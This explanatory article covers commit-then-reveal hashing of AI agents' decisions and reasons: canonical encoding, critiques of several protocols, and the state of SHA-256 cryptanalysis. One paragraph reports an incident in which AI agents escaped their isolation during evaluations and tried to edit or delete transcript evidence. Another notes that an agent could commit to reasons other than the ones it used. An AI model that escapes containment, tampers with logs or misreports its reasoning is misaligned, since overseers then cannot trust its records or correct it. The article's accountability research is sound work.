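# Commit-then-reveal records of AI decisions and reasoning

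## What committing to a decision in advance is meant to prove

A commit-then-reveal record fixes an AI system's decision and stated reasons before the system acts. Software around the system computes a short fingerprint of the record's text and sends the fingerprint to an outside party, who dates it. After the system acts, its owner discloses the full text, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches the dated one. Cryptographers have used the technique since the early 1980s. Its application to AI agents (programs that settle claims, place trades or edit files with little human supervision) is much newer and mostly limited to drafts and proposals.

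Committing to a decision in advance is meant to guard against post-hoc substitution, which is replacing the recorded decision or reasons after the action. The operator, the party that runs the AI system, usually keeps the system's logs too, so if a customer sues, the operator can hand over a record that it wrote last week and dated last year.

### Two logs that look the same

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, each run an agent for home-insurance claims. On 3 March each agent denies a customer's claim for water damage. Alder's agent has read the plumber's report, which describes a pipe that dripped for months, and the policy excludes slow leaks. The agent writes this down and sends the denial a minute later. At Birch a manager types "deny this one", and the agent sends the letter without writing down any reasons. In May Birch's customer complains. Birch asks its agent to justify the denial,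 and it produces a fluent paragraph about slow leaks, which someone adds to the log under 3 March.

Both insurers can now show an entry with a time, a decision, some reasoning and a valid signature. The example is adapted from one by Vibe Agent Making, a small vendor of logging software for AI agents. The company writes that an auditor could spend a week on either log without learning which was which. It has litigation in mind and points to *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a US class action that it says depends on whether an algorithm or a physician made the coverage decisions.

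A digital signature on the log entry doesn't prove when Birch signed it. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that somebody who held the private key signed exactly these bytes. Birch held its private key in March and still holds it in May. Because the date is part of the message, Birch could sign an entry in May and date it March.

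Many audit logs add a second protection based on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest. Most designs for AI agents use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 40, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

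That stops an intruder who can change only one line, but it does little against Birch, which owns the whole file. Birch can rewrite entry 40, recompute every later entry, and sign everything again. Vibe Agent Making concedes in another post that once a chain stops sending its digests to any public record, it can prove only that it is internally consistent.

Birch produced everything in its log and could have done so in May. A verifier (an auditor, the customer's lawyer, a court) needs at least one piece of evidence about March that Birch could not have fabricated later.

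### The protocol in five steps

A commitment can supply that fact. It is a short value, in these schemes a digest, that fixes a text without showing it. The later disclosure of the text is the opening, or reveal. For Alder's denial the whole protocol runs like this:

1. The agent decides. It writes a record with the decision, the reasons and the claim they belong to.
2. Alder's software commits. It turns the record into bytes by a fixed rule (the canonical form), adds a secret random value (the nonce) so that nobody can guess the text from the digest, and hashes the two together. Alder keeps the text and the nonce.
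3. An outside party timestamps the digest. It may sign a statement that the digest existed at a certain time, or Alder may publish the digest in a record that Alder doesn't control, such as a public blockchain. The outside party never sees the claim.
4. The agent, or the claims system that it drives, acts and sends the denial.
5. When a dispute arises, Alder opens the commitment by handing over the text and the nonce. The verifier recomputes the digest, compares it with the timestamped one, and checks that the timestamp is earlier than the denial.

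Birch can still write and hash its paragraph in May, but the digest will then get a May timestamp. If Birch did timestamp a digest in March, that digest matches only what Birch had written by then.

The idea grew out of a question the computer scientist Manuel Blum asked in the early 1980s about how two people who distrust each other could toss a coin by telephone. If Alice calls heads or tails aloud before Bob tosses, Bob can report whichever result beats her. If she keeps her call to herself until Bob has reported, she can claim to have called whatever came up. In the textbook solution, Alice sends Bob a commitment to her call, Bob tosses and reports the result, and Alice opens the commitment for Bob to check. Bob can't read the call before he reports the result, and Alice can't change it once she has sent the commitment. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau published a formal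 treatment of the idea in 1988, and commitments have since become a standard part of larger cryptographic protocols.

An insurer's commitment differs from Alice's in two ways. Bob receives Alice's commitment before he tosses the coin, so he knows the order of events first-hand. Alder's customer receives nothing on 3 March and may not know that a digest exists, so an outside timestamp has to establish the order of events. The deeper difference is that Alder is claiming to explain why something happened, and that explanation can be false on the day Alder commits to it. Alice isn't claiming anything when she calls "heads", so Bob has no reason to ask whether she was sincere.

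AI agents, like operators, can have a motive to rewrite a log. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, starts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, escaped their isolation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, documented attempts by the agents to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Brömme proposes placing digests of selected messages, human approvals and tool calls in a record outside the environment that the agents can reach. He describes an architecture but does not implement or test it, and he says it would not have stopped the attack. It would have made it harder to falsify whatever the system had captured and anchored before the tampering began.

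### The Cryptographic Proof of Autonomy Protocol

A 2026 draft from Vibe Agent Making, the Cryptographic Proof of Autonomy Protocol (CPAP), applies the scheme directly to decisions and reasons. The company presents it in a post that is meant to be the readable version of a longer specification on Zenodo, an open repository. Besides addressing substitution after the fact, CPAP aims to establish whether the decision was made by the agent or by a person steering it.

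CPAP has five layers. The identity layer gives the agent a name tied to its signing keys. The provenance layer writes every input, decision and action into a hash chain and periodically sends digests to the Bitcoin blockchain and to timestamp authorities. The isolation layer runs the agent's reasoning code inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that should keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing the contents, and passes all inputs through a gateway that logs and signs them. The commitment layer is the five-step protocol in which the agent seals its decision and reasoning in a hash, acts, and then reveals them. The behaviour layer records patterns such as response timing and typical errors, on the theory that a steered agent behaves differently from an unsteered one. The company treats these patterns only as corroboration because a capable adversary can imitate them, though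 it expects imitation to be much harder over 100 sessions and 90 days than over one session. A weak claim of autonomy needs three of the layers, while a strong one needs all five plus a long behavioural history.

The company's central security claim about the commitment layer is that an operator who wants to substitute a different decision afterwards "has to break SHA-256 or compromise the TEE" (the enclave). This is true if the operator tries to pass off a different text as the source of a digest that already has an outside timestamp, but other attacks require neither.

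Committing to a decision in advance is meant to prove, among other things, when the decision was made. *Chain of Consciousness* (Alex, Charlie and colleagues, 2026), the vendor's specification for the logging system underneath CPAP, states that self-attested timestamps prove nothing about when events occurred, and that only outside anchoring protects against an operator who fabricates entries. It recommends a signed timestamp for every event and a Bitcoin anchor once a day. An operator that skips the per-event timestamps and keeps the daily anchor has up to a day to rewrite a decision without breaking SHA-256.

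An even easier route for Birch is for its manager to type "deny this one" before the agent commits. The agent then writes the paragraph about slow leaks, hashes it, gets a timestamp, and denies the claim a minute later, and every check passes. CPAP relies on the gateway to log the manager's instruction as an input, and the company adds that if the log is missing, "the verifier can see the gap". That seems too hopeful, because a verifier can see a gap only if something else shows that an input arrived, and a manager who bypasses the gateway leaves no such trace. Brömme notes that anchoring cannot recover an event that nobody captured.

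The post is also inconsistent about what a hash chain can prove. It opens by explaining that provenance chains show that somebody recorded a decision, but not who originated it. It later defines four levels of autonomy and states that hash chains alone are enough to verify the lowest, at which nobody outside the agent determined the output at the moment of decision. Birch's log, which the company itself uses to illustrate the first claim, is a counterexample to the second because its chain is valid.

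CPAP proves only that a "deterministic decision kernel", a small program with fixed rules, was run. It logs the language model's evaluation that feeds the kernel but doesn't prove it, because proving cryptographically that a large language model produced a given output is still impractical at production scale, as the company acknowledges. At Alder, the kernel might contain a rule such as "if the damage came from a slow leak, deny". The customer would dispute how the language model read the plumber's report, and CPAP only logs that reading.

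CPAP also calls for some caution because it is an unreviewed version 0.1. The company says that it asserts the combination of the five layers on engineering grounds and has no security proof for it. Such a proof matters because parts that are secure separately can be insecure together. For example, a genuine timestamp and a genuine enclave signature prove little together if nothing forces them to refer to the same record. The design doesn't cover a compromise of the enclave's manufacturer. The post contains no measurements, and it gives verification time as milliseconds in one place and as a target of under five seconds in another. *Chain of Consciousness*, which is credited to four of the vendor's own AI agents, reports that the logging system had run in production since 17 March 2026 and held over 3,000 entries and more than 640 outside anchors by April. If accurate, this is evidence that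 the logging works day to day, but it doesn't show how well the system withstands a dishonest operator. The company also has a commercial interest, since Vibe Agent Making's *Hosted Chain of Consciousness* offers the logging as a service and lists insurance underwriters among its intended customers.

CPAP may not be the first protocol of its kind, despite the company's claim. *Proofs of Autonomy*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper by Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, had already proposed binding each agent action to a verifiable trace of its execution, with a fixed "Agent Card" that specifies the agent's configuration and the kinds of proof it accepts. That scheme focuses on how an action came about, while CPAP also seals the stated reasons beforehand.

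The company bases part of its case on European law, but its post wrongly states that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires tamper-evident logs. The article, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, and the logs must help with spotting risks and monitoring the system after sale and in operation. It does not mention tamper evidence, hashes, signatures or the six-month retention period that the post also attributes to it. (Later, the post more accurately describes tamper evidence as exceeding the article's "implicit expectation".) The post also gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duties start, which is no longer correct. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and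 in national arrangements for checking conformity. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An insurer like Alder has no duty under Article 12 today, and will have one once the duties apply only if its agent counts as high-risk.

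### What a verifier may want to establish

It is tempting to treat a matching hash as proof that the record is "genuine". Brömme is careful here. A match, he writes, supports the claim that a particular text existed in a particular form by a particular time. It does not by itself establish who wrote the text, whether anyone authorised it, or whether it is true, and a compromised logging system could suppress what really happened and anchor a harmless substitute. For the denial of 3 March, the customer's lawyer might want any of the following from Alder:

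1. The text that Alder opens is the text that Alder hashed.
2. The digest existed before the denial went out.
3. The denial carries out the decision in the text. Alder did not commit to one action and take another.
4. The set of records is complete. Alder did not also commit to an approval, ready to open whichever record suited it, and it has not held back records that look bad.
5. The program that Alder names wrote the text, without a manager's hidden instruction.
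6. The slow leak is the real reason why the agent denied the claim.

These claims need different evidence, and they get harder to prove roughly in that order. A laptop can check in a fraction of a second whether the revealed text and nonce match the dated digest. But the hash provides no evidence about whether the slow leak actually led the agent to deny the claim, because that depends on the inner workings of a language model.

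## How the commitment is built and checked

To check Alder's record, a verifier has to hash exactly the bytes that Alder hashed on 3 March. Alder therefore has to settle beforehand what goes into the record and how software turns it into bytes. A fairly complete commitment *c* looks like this:

c = SHA-256(encode(label, decision number, model version, input digest, decision, reasoning, nonce))

Here *encode* is the canonical form. No standard prescribes these seven fields, and existing designs use different subsets of them. Leaving one out has a specific cost:

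| Field | What it fixes | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The purpose of the digest | Alder presents an old test run as the record of a real decision |
| Decision number | The record's place in Alder's sequence | Alder uses one record for two similar claims, or drops one without leaving a gap |
| Model version | The model that Alder says it used | Alder later names a better model, or blames one it has withdrawn |
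| Input digest | The documents that the agent received | Alder adds the plumber's report to the file in May and says the agent read it |
| Decision | The outcome | Alder attaches vague reasons to whichever outcome suits it |
| Reasoning | The stated grounds | Alder writes the grounds in May |
| Nonce | Nothing about the decision (it hides the text) | Outsiders guess the text from the digest |

The label matters once Alder hashes more than one kind of thing. *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds a label into the hash function itself, so hashing the same text as a "key fingerprint" and as an "email signature" gives unrelated results. SHA-256 doesn't take a label, so Alder has to include it in the text being hashed. One draft in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the change requests for the Ethereum blockchain, hashes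 several identifiers of this kind, including the blockchain, the policy domain and a number that rises with each of the agent's actions, so nobody can reuse a commitment on another chain or under another policy.

The formula has no separate field for the agent's identity, and it probably should. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that a log entry for an agent's action bind the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the position in the session. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents commit to forecasts on a blockchain, the commitment covers the round number, the predictions and a random value. The agent's address appears only in the signed message around the commitment. Unless the contract rejects repeated digests, a forecaster could copy a rival's digest, sign it with its own key, wait for the rival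 to reveal its predictions and random value, and then submit the same values. Hashing the address with the predictions would prevent this.

The input digest keeps the record short and lets Alder open it without handing over the whole claim file. But opening the record reveals the digest, and if the input was a short form with a name and a date of birth, somebody could guess the input and check the guess against the digest. Alder should therefore include a separate nonce in the input digest.

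### Binding and hiding

Binding protects the customer against Alder, and hiding keeps the text secret from everyone else who sees the digest. *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023) gives the standard definitions, where Commit(m; r) is a commitment to the message m with randomness r. In Alder's case, r is the nonce and m is the rest of the record.

- Binding: no efficient program can produce, except with negligible probability, a commitment c and two openings (m₀, r₀) and (m₁, r₁) such that m₀ ≠ m₁ and Commit(m₀; r₀) = c = Commit(m₁; r₁).
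- Hiding: an attacker names two messages, m₀ and m₁. A referee tosses a coin, commits to one of them with fresh randomness, and gives the attacker c. No efficient attacker can tell which message it was with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

"Negligible" means the probability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter λ, which here is the length of the nonce in bits.

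Binding follows almost directly from collision resistance. If Alder could open c both as "deny" and as "approve", it would have two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, and finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations. This argument doesn't depend on the nonce, and *Commitment Schemes* (2010), a set of University of Tartu lecture slides, constructs a binding commitment from the hash h(m) alone. But the argument does require *encode* to give different bytes for different records, and real software sometimes fails to do this.

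A collision-resistant hash function doesn't necessarily hide its input. For example, a function could output the first letter of the text followed by the text's SHA-256 digest. Collisions would be at least as hard to find as in SHA-256, but a commitment to a bare decision would reveal its first letter, "a" or "d". Adding a nonce at the end of the text wouldn't hide that letter. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, state that H(m, w) hides m if w is pseudo-random, but this shorthand leaves out an assumption about H.

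The usual assumption is the random oracle model, which treats H as a truly random function that everyone, including the attacker, can use only by submitting inputs and receiving outputs. The attacker then learns nothing about m from c until it submits a query containing the right nonce. Rotem proves that after q queries the attacker wins the hiding game with probability at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q), and that a cheating committer breaks binding with probability at most (q² + 1)/2^λ if digests are λ bits long. For λ = 256 and q = 2⁸⁰, or about a trillion trillion queries, the attacker's advantage over a coin toss is at most about 2⁻¹⁷⁶, and the chance of breaking binding is at most about 2⁻⁹⁶.

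But SHA-256 is a fixed public program, and Rotem says that using it in place of a random function is a heuristic. Cryptographers have constructed artificial schemes that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real hash function. He adds that nobody has broken a natural scheme this way.

Lecture notes from Stanford University advise against using plain SHA-256 as a random oracle and recommend SHA-3 or carefully padded SHA-2. The best-known reason is length extension. SHA-256 processes a text block by block, and its digest is the internal state after the last block. Anyone who knows a text's digest and length can compute the digest of that text with some padding and extra words added, without seeing the text. A rival could derive a second commitment from Alder's and open it once Alder had opened the original. This doesn't expose Alder's text, and a strict format prevents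 the attack because the padding starts with a byte that cannot follow the end of a valid JSON record. I think this is more a reason to parse strictly than to abandon SHA-256.

Pedersen commitments don't need a random oracle. The committer computes c = gʳ·hˣ in a group where discrete logarithms are hard to find, and c hides the number x perfectly, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Rotem notes that no scheme can be both binding and hiding against unlimited attackers, so binding here depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. Alder would gain little from this scheme. A page of reasoning isn't a number in the group, so Alder would have to hash it first, and binding would again depend on the hash function.

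### Guessing the text

Suppose Alder commits to the word "deny" without a nonce and publishes the digest. An outsider can hash "approve" and "deny" and see which one matches. The commitment is still binding, but it doesn't hide the decision.

Adding the reasons makes guessing harder, but it's hard to say by how much. Many agents fill in templates, and an attacker with the same model and a similar claim file could generate thousands of likely texts and hash each one. A random 256-bit nonce removes the problem, because the attacker would have to try each text with up to 2²⁵⁶ nonces. Alder has to draw a fresh nonce for each record. If it reuses one, opening one record exposes the others that use it to guessing.

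If an insurer sends its letter a minute after publishing the digest, an early guess at the contents does little harm. But a digest on a public blockchain is permanent, so a guess years later could still confirm something private about a customer. An early guess can hurt a trading agent more, because rivals who work out from the digest that it is about to buy can buy first.

Designers also use the word "nonce" for a number that only has to be unique, such as a counter that stops somebody from submitting the same message twice but hides nothing. *Foresight Arena* hashes a 32-byte random "salt" with the predictions and puts a separate "nonce" in the signed message. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) includes a nonce in each request, but its identifier for the agent is a hash without fresh randomness, and the paper acknowledges the lack of randomised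 hiding as a limitation. PROOF Protocol (2026), a scheme for recording predictions on the Solana blockchain, gives its formula as the SHA-256 of the prediction, a timestamp and a public key. The formula includes no secret random value, so anyone who knows the time and the key can test guesses at a short prediction.

### Turning the record into bytes

An encoding can fail by giving two different records the same bytes. Suppose Alder's software joins a payout of 120 and a decision number of 45 into "12045". In May, Alder can open the same digest as a payout of 1,204 in decision 5. The digest therefore doesn't bind Alder to a single record, and Alder doesn't need to find a collision in SHA-256 because the bytes are identical.

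The remedy is to mark where each field ends, usually by writing its length in front of it. NIST defines the TupleHash function for this purpose, and it gives different results for ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd"). gno.land's *commit*, a small library for AI-agent demonstrations on a blockchain, also adds lengths before applying SHA-256. PROOF Protocol's formula puts plus signs between its fields. If these mean the fields are joined with no separator, digits could move from the end of a prediction into the timestamp without changing the hash. Joining fields this way is safe when only one of them can vary in length. In *Foresight Arena*, the round number and the salt have fixed lengths, so everything between them must be the predictions.

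The opposite failure occurs when one record gives different bytes on different machines. Most agent software stores records as JSON, a text format made of named fields. JSON allows "decision" to come before or after "claim", spaces between fields, and a sum written as 4.50 or 4.5, but each variation changes the digest. Brömme warns that two systems may hash different bytes for what they treat as the same event. This makes an honest operator fail its own audit and lets a dishonest one blame a software update for any record that doesn't match.

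*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a widely cited remedy, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. The RFC is informational, not an official internet standard. The scheme removes the spaces between elements, writes strings and numbers the way JavaScript does, sorts the field names at every level, and encodes the result as UTF-8, the most common way of storing text as bytes. For example, 4.50 becomes 4.5, and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. Lists keep their order. The input may not contain the same field name twice, because one program might read the first "decision" in a record and another program the last.

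The scheme leaves some traps for the person who designs the record:

- Numbers have limited precision. The whole numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 come out as the same bytes, so two long claim numbers could become indistinguishable. Rundgren and colleagues require software to store numbers that don't fit as strings, and they warn about rounding in sums of money.
- Programs may reformat values before hashing. In one of their examples, a parser turns the string "055" into "55" and adds ".000" to the seconds of a timestamp.
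- Unicode allows two spellings of some characters. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look identical on screen. The scheme leaves both as they are, so any program that converts one into the other changes the digest.

Some implementations only approximate the canonical JSON scheme in RFC 8785. Ataraxia Labs describes a canonical JSON for its agent receipts that sorts field names by their UTF-8 bytes, while RFC 8785 sorts them by UTF-16, the 16-bit units that JavaScript uses. The two orders agree for plain English names but can differ for names with emoji. A software kit on docs.rs, the documentation site for the Rust language, is described as following the logic of RFC 8785 by relying on the order in which the programmer declared the fields. This produces the right bytes only if the fields were declared in sorted order.

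Alder can avoid most of this by storing the exact bytes it hashed and handing those over. Canonicalization is useful mainly when databases and other programs parse and rebuild the record. The verifier should still parse the original bytes strictly, because a record with two "decision" fields would pass the hash check but leave it unclear which decision Alder made.

### The verifier's steps

The verifier needs the opened record with its nonce, the published description of the format, and the claim file. It then works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

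1. Fetch c and its timestamp from the outside party, not from Alder. If there is no such digest, Alder either never committed or has pointed to the wrong entry.
2. Parse the record. If a field is missing, a name occurs twice or the nonce has the wrong length, the record has no agreed meaning. This may be a bug.
3. Compare the label and decision number with those expected for this denial. If they differ, Alder committed to something, but for another purpose or another claim.
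4. Encode the fields in canonical form. If this fails, for example because of invalid Unicode, Alder's software broke its own format.
5. Compute c′ = SHA-256(encoded record) and compare it with c. If they differ, the text, the nonce or the encoding isn't what Alder hashed.
6. Hash the documents in the claim file, with their nonce if they have one, and compare the result with the input digest. If they differ, the file has changed since the decision, or somebody has re-saved a document in another format.
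7. Validate the timestamp and compare it with the time of the denial. If the timestamp is later, Alder could have written the record after the fact.

The order of the checks roughly follows Rundgren and colleagues, who require software to parse the data and check it against the rules for its context before verifying a signature, and to abort if any step fails. On Kamu, a data platform whose servers commit to their answers, callers are instructed to confirm that the signing key belongs to the server they queried, then recompute the output hash, then the input hash.

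A mismatch in step 5 is hard to interpret because the digest doesn't show how much of the text changed, so the verifier can't tell an export error from fraud. Separate digests for the parts help locate the change. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) hashes the inputs and the result separately, then wraps both in a decision hash, so a verifier can distinguish changed inputs from a changed result. But if Alder published a separate digest of the word "deny" without a nonce, the two-guess attack would work again. Alder can also prevent many accidental mismatches by running steps 2 to 5 itself right after committing, while it still has the original record.

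### Who computes the hash

A language model cannot be relied on to compute SHA-256 in its own text, so an ordinary program has to do it. In one arrangement, the agent calls that program as a tool and chooses whether to commit, when, and which text to pass on. It could therefore act first and commit afterwards, or commit to reasons other than the ones it used.

In the other arrangement, software around the model intercepts the output and commits to it automatically. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) assigns this job to a mediator, a component between the reasoning model and the data. The model receives only what the mediator passes to it, and the mediator seals the canonical record together with a digest of the action's exact effect. This design is better for guarding against an unreliable agent, because the mediator has direct access to what the model received.

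It helps much less against a dishonest operator, since Birch runs its own mediator and can feed it any text. Brömme recommends tying each event to an authenticated agent, person or system before hashing, and making each anchoring transaction traceable to an authorised component. That would help Birch find out which employee or program submitted a false record, but an outsider would still have to trust Birch's records of their identities.

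Whoever computes the hash also handles the nonce. The nonce should come from the operating system's random number generator, because a language model asked for a random number tends to give a predictable one. Alder then has to keep the nonce secret and safe for as long as a dispute might arise. If it leaks, outsiders can check guesses at the text against the hash, and if Alder loses it, Alder can't open the commitment.

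### SOLPRISM and ClawCommit

Two hackathon projects from 2026 use different blockchains. SOLPRISM commits AI reasoning to Solana and is intended mainly for trading agents. *ClawCommit*, by Armogida, describes a similar protocol for BNB Chain, intended for decisions such as approving a change to a program's code. ClawCommit uses keccak256, the hash function used by Ethereum, which is not vulnerable to length-extension attacks. Keccak256 is closely related to SHA-3 but produces different digests, so a verifier who picks the wrong library function will get a digest that doesn't match the commitment.

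| | SOLPRISM | ClawCommit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | SHA-256 | keccak256 |
| Label | None described | None |
| Decision number | In the address of the on-chain record, not described as part of the hash | Assigned by the contract, outside the hash (batches hash a position number) |
| Model version | Sent alongside the hash | In the hash |
| Input | "Context" in the hashed text | Full prompt in the hash |
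| Decision | In the hashed text | The model's output |
| Reasoning | Confidence and alternatives in the hashed text | No separate field |
| Secret nonce | None described | In the hash, random or a counter |
| Encoding | Structured text, no canonical form named | Ethereum's abi.encode, which records lengths |

SOLPRISM's main weakness is its nonce, which its developers mention only as an input to the on-chain record's address, which has to be public for anyone to find the record. If the hashed text contains no separate secret value, a rival who knows a bot's template could hash likely trades and compare them with the commitment in the minutes before the bot trades. The free text in the reasoning would slow the rival down, but nobody has measured by how much.

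ClawCommit includes a nonce in the hash, and its example commands use a 32-byte value. Its adapter for Google's Gemini models also allows a counter as the nonce, which would make the guessing attack possible again. The larger gap is that the reasoning is missing. In Armogida's own example, the prompt is "Should we rebalance treasury?" and the output is "APPROVE_REBALANCE". An operator could commit to that prompt and output, pass every check, and write the reasons a month later. The example's model version is "clawcommit-v2.0", which names the tool rather than an AI model, and the contract accepts any string in that field.

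Armogida's replay tool only recomputes the hash from the revealed fields. It does not rerun the model, although Armogida calls the verification "deterministic replay". That limit is sensible, because the same model often gives slightly different outputs on different runs, but it means that a successful replay does not show whether the model would make the same decision again. SOLPRISM's protocol proves only that a text existed, although its developers claim that it proves "what the agent was thinking".

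In both projects, a program on the blockchain recomputes the hash when the record is opened, so the verifier doesn't depend on the operator's software for that step. SOLPRISM's developers say they have also given up the ability to change their program. But checking the record this way makes its contents public. ClawCommit's reveal transaction contains the full prompt and output, which for Alder would mean putting a customer's claim on a blockchain permanently. Alder could instead use the same formula, publish only the hash, and open the record privately to the customer's lawyer.

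Armogida estimates that committing and revealing one decision costs about $0.25, and reports 56 passing tests for code that AI agents wrote in about four hours. SOLPRISM's developers, who also have a token to promote, put the transaction fee for a commitment at about 0.000005 SOL (Solana's currency) and report more than 300 committed reasoning traces, some of them on a test network. These figures don't show that an outside auditor has ever relied on either system.

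## What it would take to break the hash

How much work it takes to break binding depends on who is attacking, and on whether they started before or after the commitment.

### Collisions and second preimages

Suppose Birch plans its fraud in advance and looks for a "deny" record and an "approve" record with the same digest. Because Birch writes both texts, it can make many versions of each by changing the nonce and hash them all until any "deny" version matches any "approve" version. With N versions of each text there are N² pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely once N is around 2¹²⁸. The same effect makes it likely that two people in a room of 23 share a birthday.

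Suppose a customer wants to forge an "approve" record that matches the digest Alder published in March. The digest is already fixed, so finding a match would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The forged record would be a second preimage, which is a different input with the same digest as a given input. A forger trying to match any one of a million published digests would need about 2²³⁶ attempts. Alder faces the same difficulty as the customer if it commits honestly in March and wants to replace the record in May. Only an operator that prepares both texts before committing can use the easier attack.

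Bitcoin miners compete by computing SHA-256, so their hash rate gives a sense of how large 2¹²⁸ is. In 2026 they make roughly 10²¹ guesses a second, and each guess applies the function twice, for about 2 × 10²¹ hashes a second.

- 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ hashes
- 3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ (2 × 10²¹ per second) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ seconds
- 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁹ years

Finding a collision would take somewhat longer than the Earth has existed, and finding a second preimage would take about 2 × 10⁴⁸ years. Real mining chips can hash only Bitcoin block headers, so Birch would have to build its own machines. Memory requirements wouldn't protect the customer, because Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener showed in the 1990s a way for many machines to search for collisions together without storing every digest.

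These figures hold only if brute force is the best attack. A flaw in SHA-256 could greatly reduce the computation needed, and cryptographers look for such flaws by attacking shortened versions of the function.

### What a step is

SHA-256 takes 64 steps to mix each 512-bit block of a text into its internal state, which consists of eight 32-bit words called a to h. Step t computes two sums, which wrap around at 2³²:

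T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K[t] + W[t]

T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

Each word then moves along one place, so b takes the old value of a, c takes the old value of b, and so on. The exceptions are e, which becomes d + T₁, and a, which becomes T₁ + T₂. The Σ functions combine three rotated copies of a word. Ch uses each bit of e to choose between the matching bits of f and g, and Maj takes the majority of three bits. K[t] is a constant and W[t] is a word derived from the message. After the last step, SHA-256 adds the state from before the block, so running the steps backwards is not enough to recover the input.

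A block contains only 16 message words, W[0] to W[15]. SHA-256 computes the other 48 from them:

W[t] = σ₁(W[t−2]) + W[t−7] + σ₀(W[t−15]) + W[t−16]

Here σ₀ and σ₁ mix rotated and shifted copies of a word. An attack on "38-step SHA-256" targets a version that stops after 38 steps.

### The attack records in 2026

In 2008 Indesteege, Mendel and colleagues found collisions for 24 steps of SHA-256 with a complexity of 2^28.5. Five years later a theoretical attack reached 31 steps, and no attack reached more for over a decade. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) then made the 31-step attack practical in *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256*, producing two actual messages with the same digest.

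Progress then sped up. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 37 steps using software that searches for useful patterns of differences between two messages, which cryptographers had previously constructed by hand. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a practical attack on 35 steps. A follow-up preprint, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), added a theoretical attack on 38 steps and greatly reduced the computing resources needed for the 36-step attack. Despite the title, the 39-step result applies to SHA-512, a larger hash function in the same family, and the method fails on 39-step SHA-256.

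Preimage attacks, which look for any text with a given digest, cover more steps but save almost no computation over brute force. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the record from 45 steps to 47. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) lists how much computation these attacks need and adds practical attacks on versions with only 19 and 20 steps.

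| Attack | Steps (of 64) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 31 | 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads |
| Collision | 35 | Practical |
| Collision | 36 | 2^58.1 |
| Collision | 38 | 2^104.3 |
| Collision by brute force | 64 | About 2^128 |
| Preimage | 19 | 1.2 to 86.4 seconds on one processor core, after 18 seconds of preparation |
| Preimage | 20 | 2^46.6 |
| Preimage | 24 | 2^240 |
| Preimage | 46 | 2^254.5 |
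| Preimage | 47 | 2^255.6 |
| Preimage by brute force | 64 | About 2^256 |

A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could do the work of the 36-step attack in about a year. The 38-step attack would take the whole Bitcoin network about 400 years, if its chips could run it. Brute force takes only about 1.3 times as much work as the 47-step preimage attack.

The 20-step preimages are the closest to what a forger of records would want. They took Wain 191 hours on a ten-core Apple computer, and some begin with a block of plain text chosen in advance, followed by a block computed to produce the required digest. Attacking 24 steps instead of 20 raises the work required by the best listed attack from 2^46.6 to 2^240. Li and colleagues described their 31-step collision as practically cracking nearly half of SHA-256, but also said it was far from threatening the full function. The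 first description is misleading because some steps take more work to attack than others.

In the 35-step collision, the attackers change nine message words (W[4] to W[8], W[12], W[13], W[20] and W[22]) so that the changes cancel out in the state. The changes also cancel out in the formula for the later words, so W[23] to W[34] are the same for both messages and the last 12 steps add no new differences. But W[20] is the only changed word in the formula for W[35], so nothing cancels its change there, and a 36th step would bring a difference back.

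Li and colleagues reached 36 and 37 steps by shifting the whole pattern one and two places later. Each shift leaves the attackers with less direct control, so more of the pattern has to hold by chance, and at 38 steps the probability was too low. The follow-up found a better pattern for 38 steps but had the same problem at 39.

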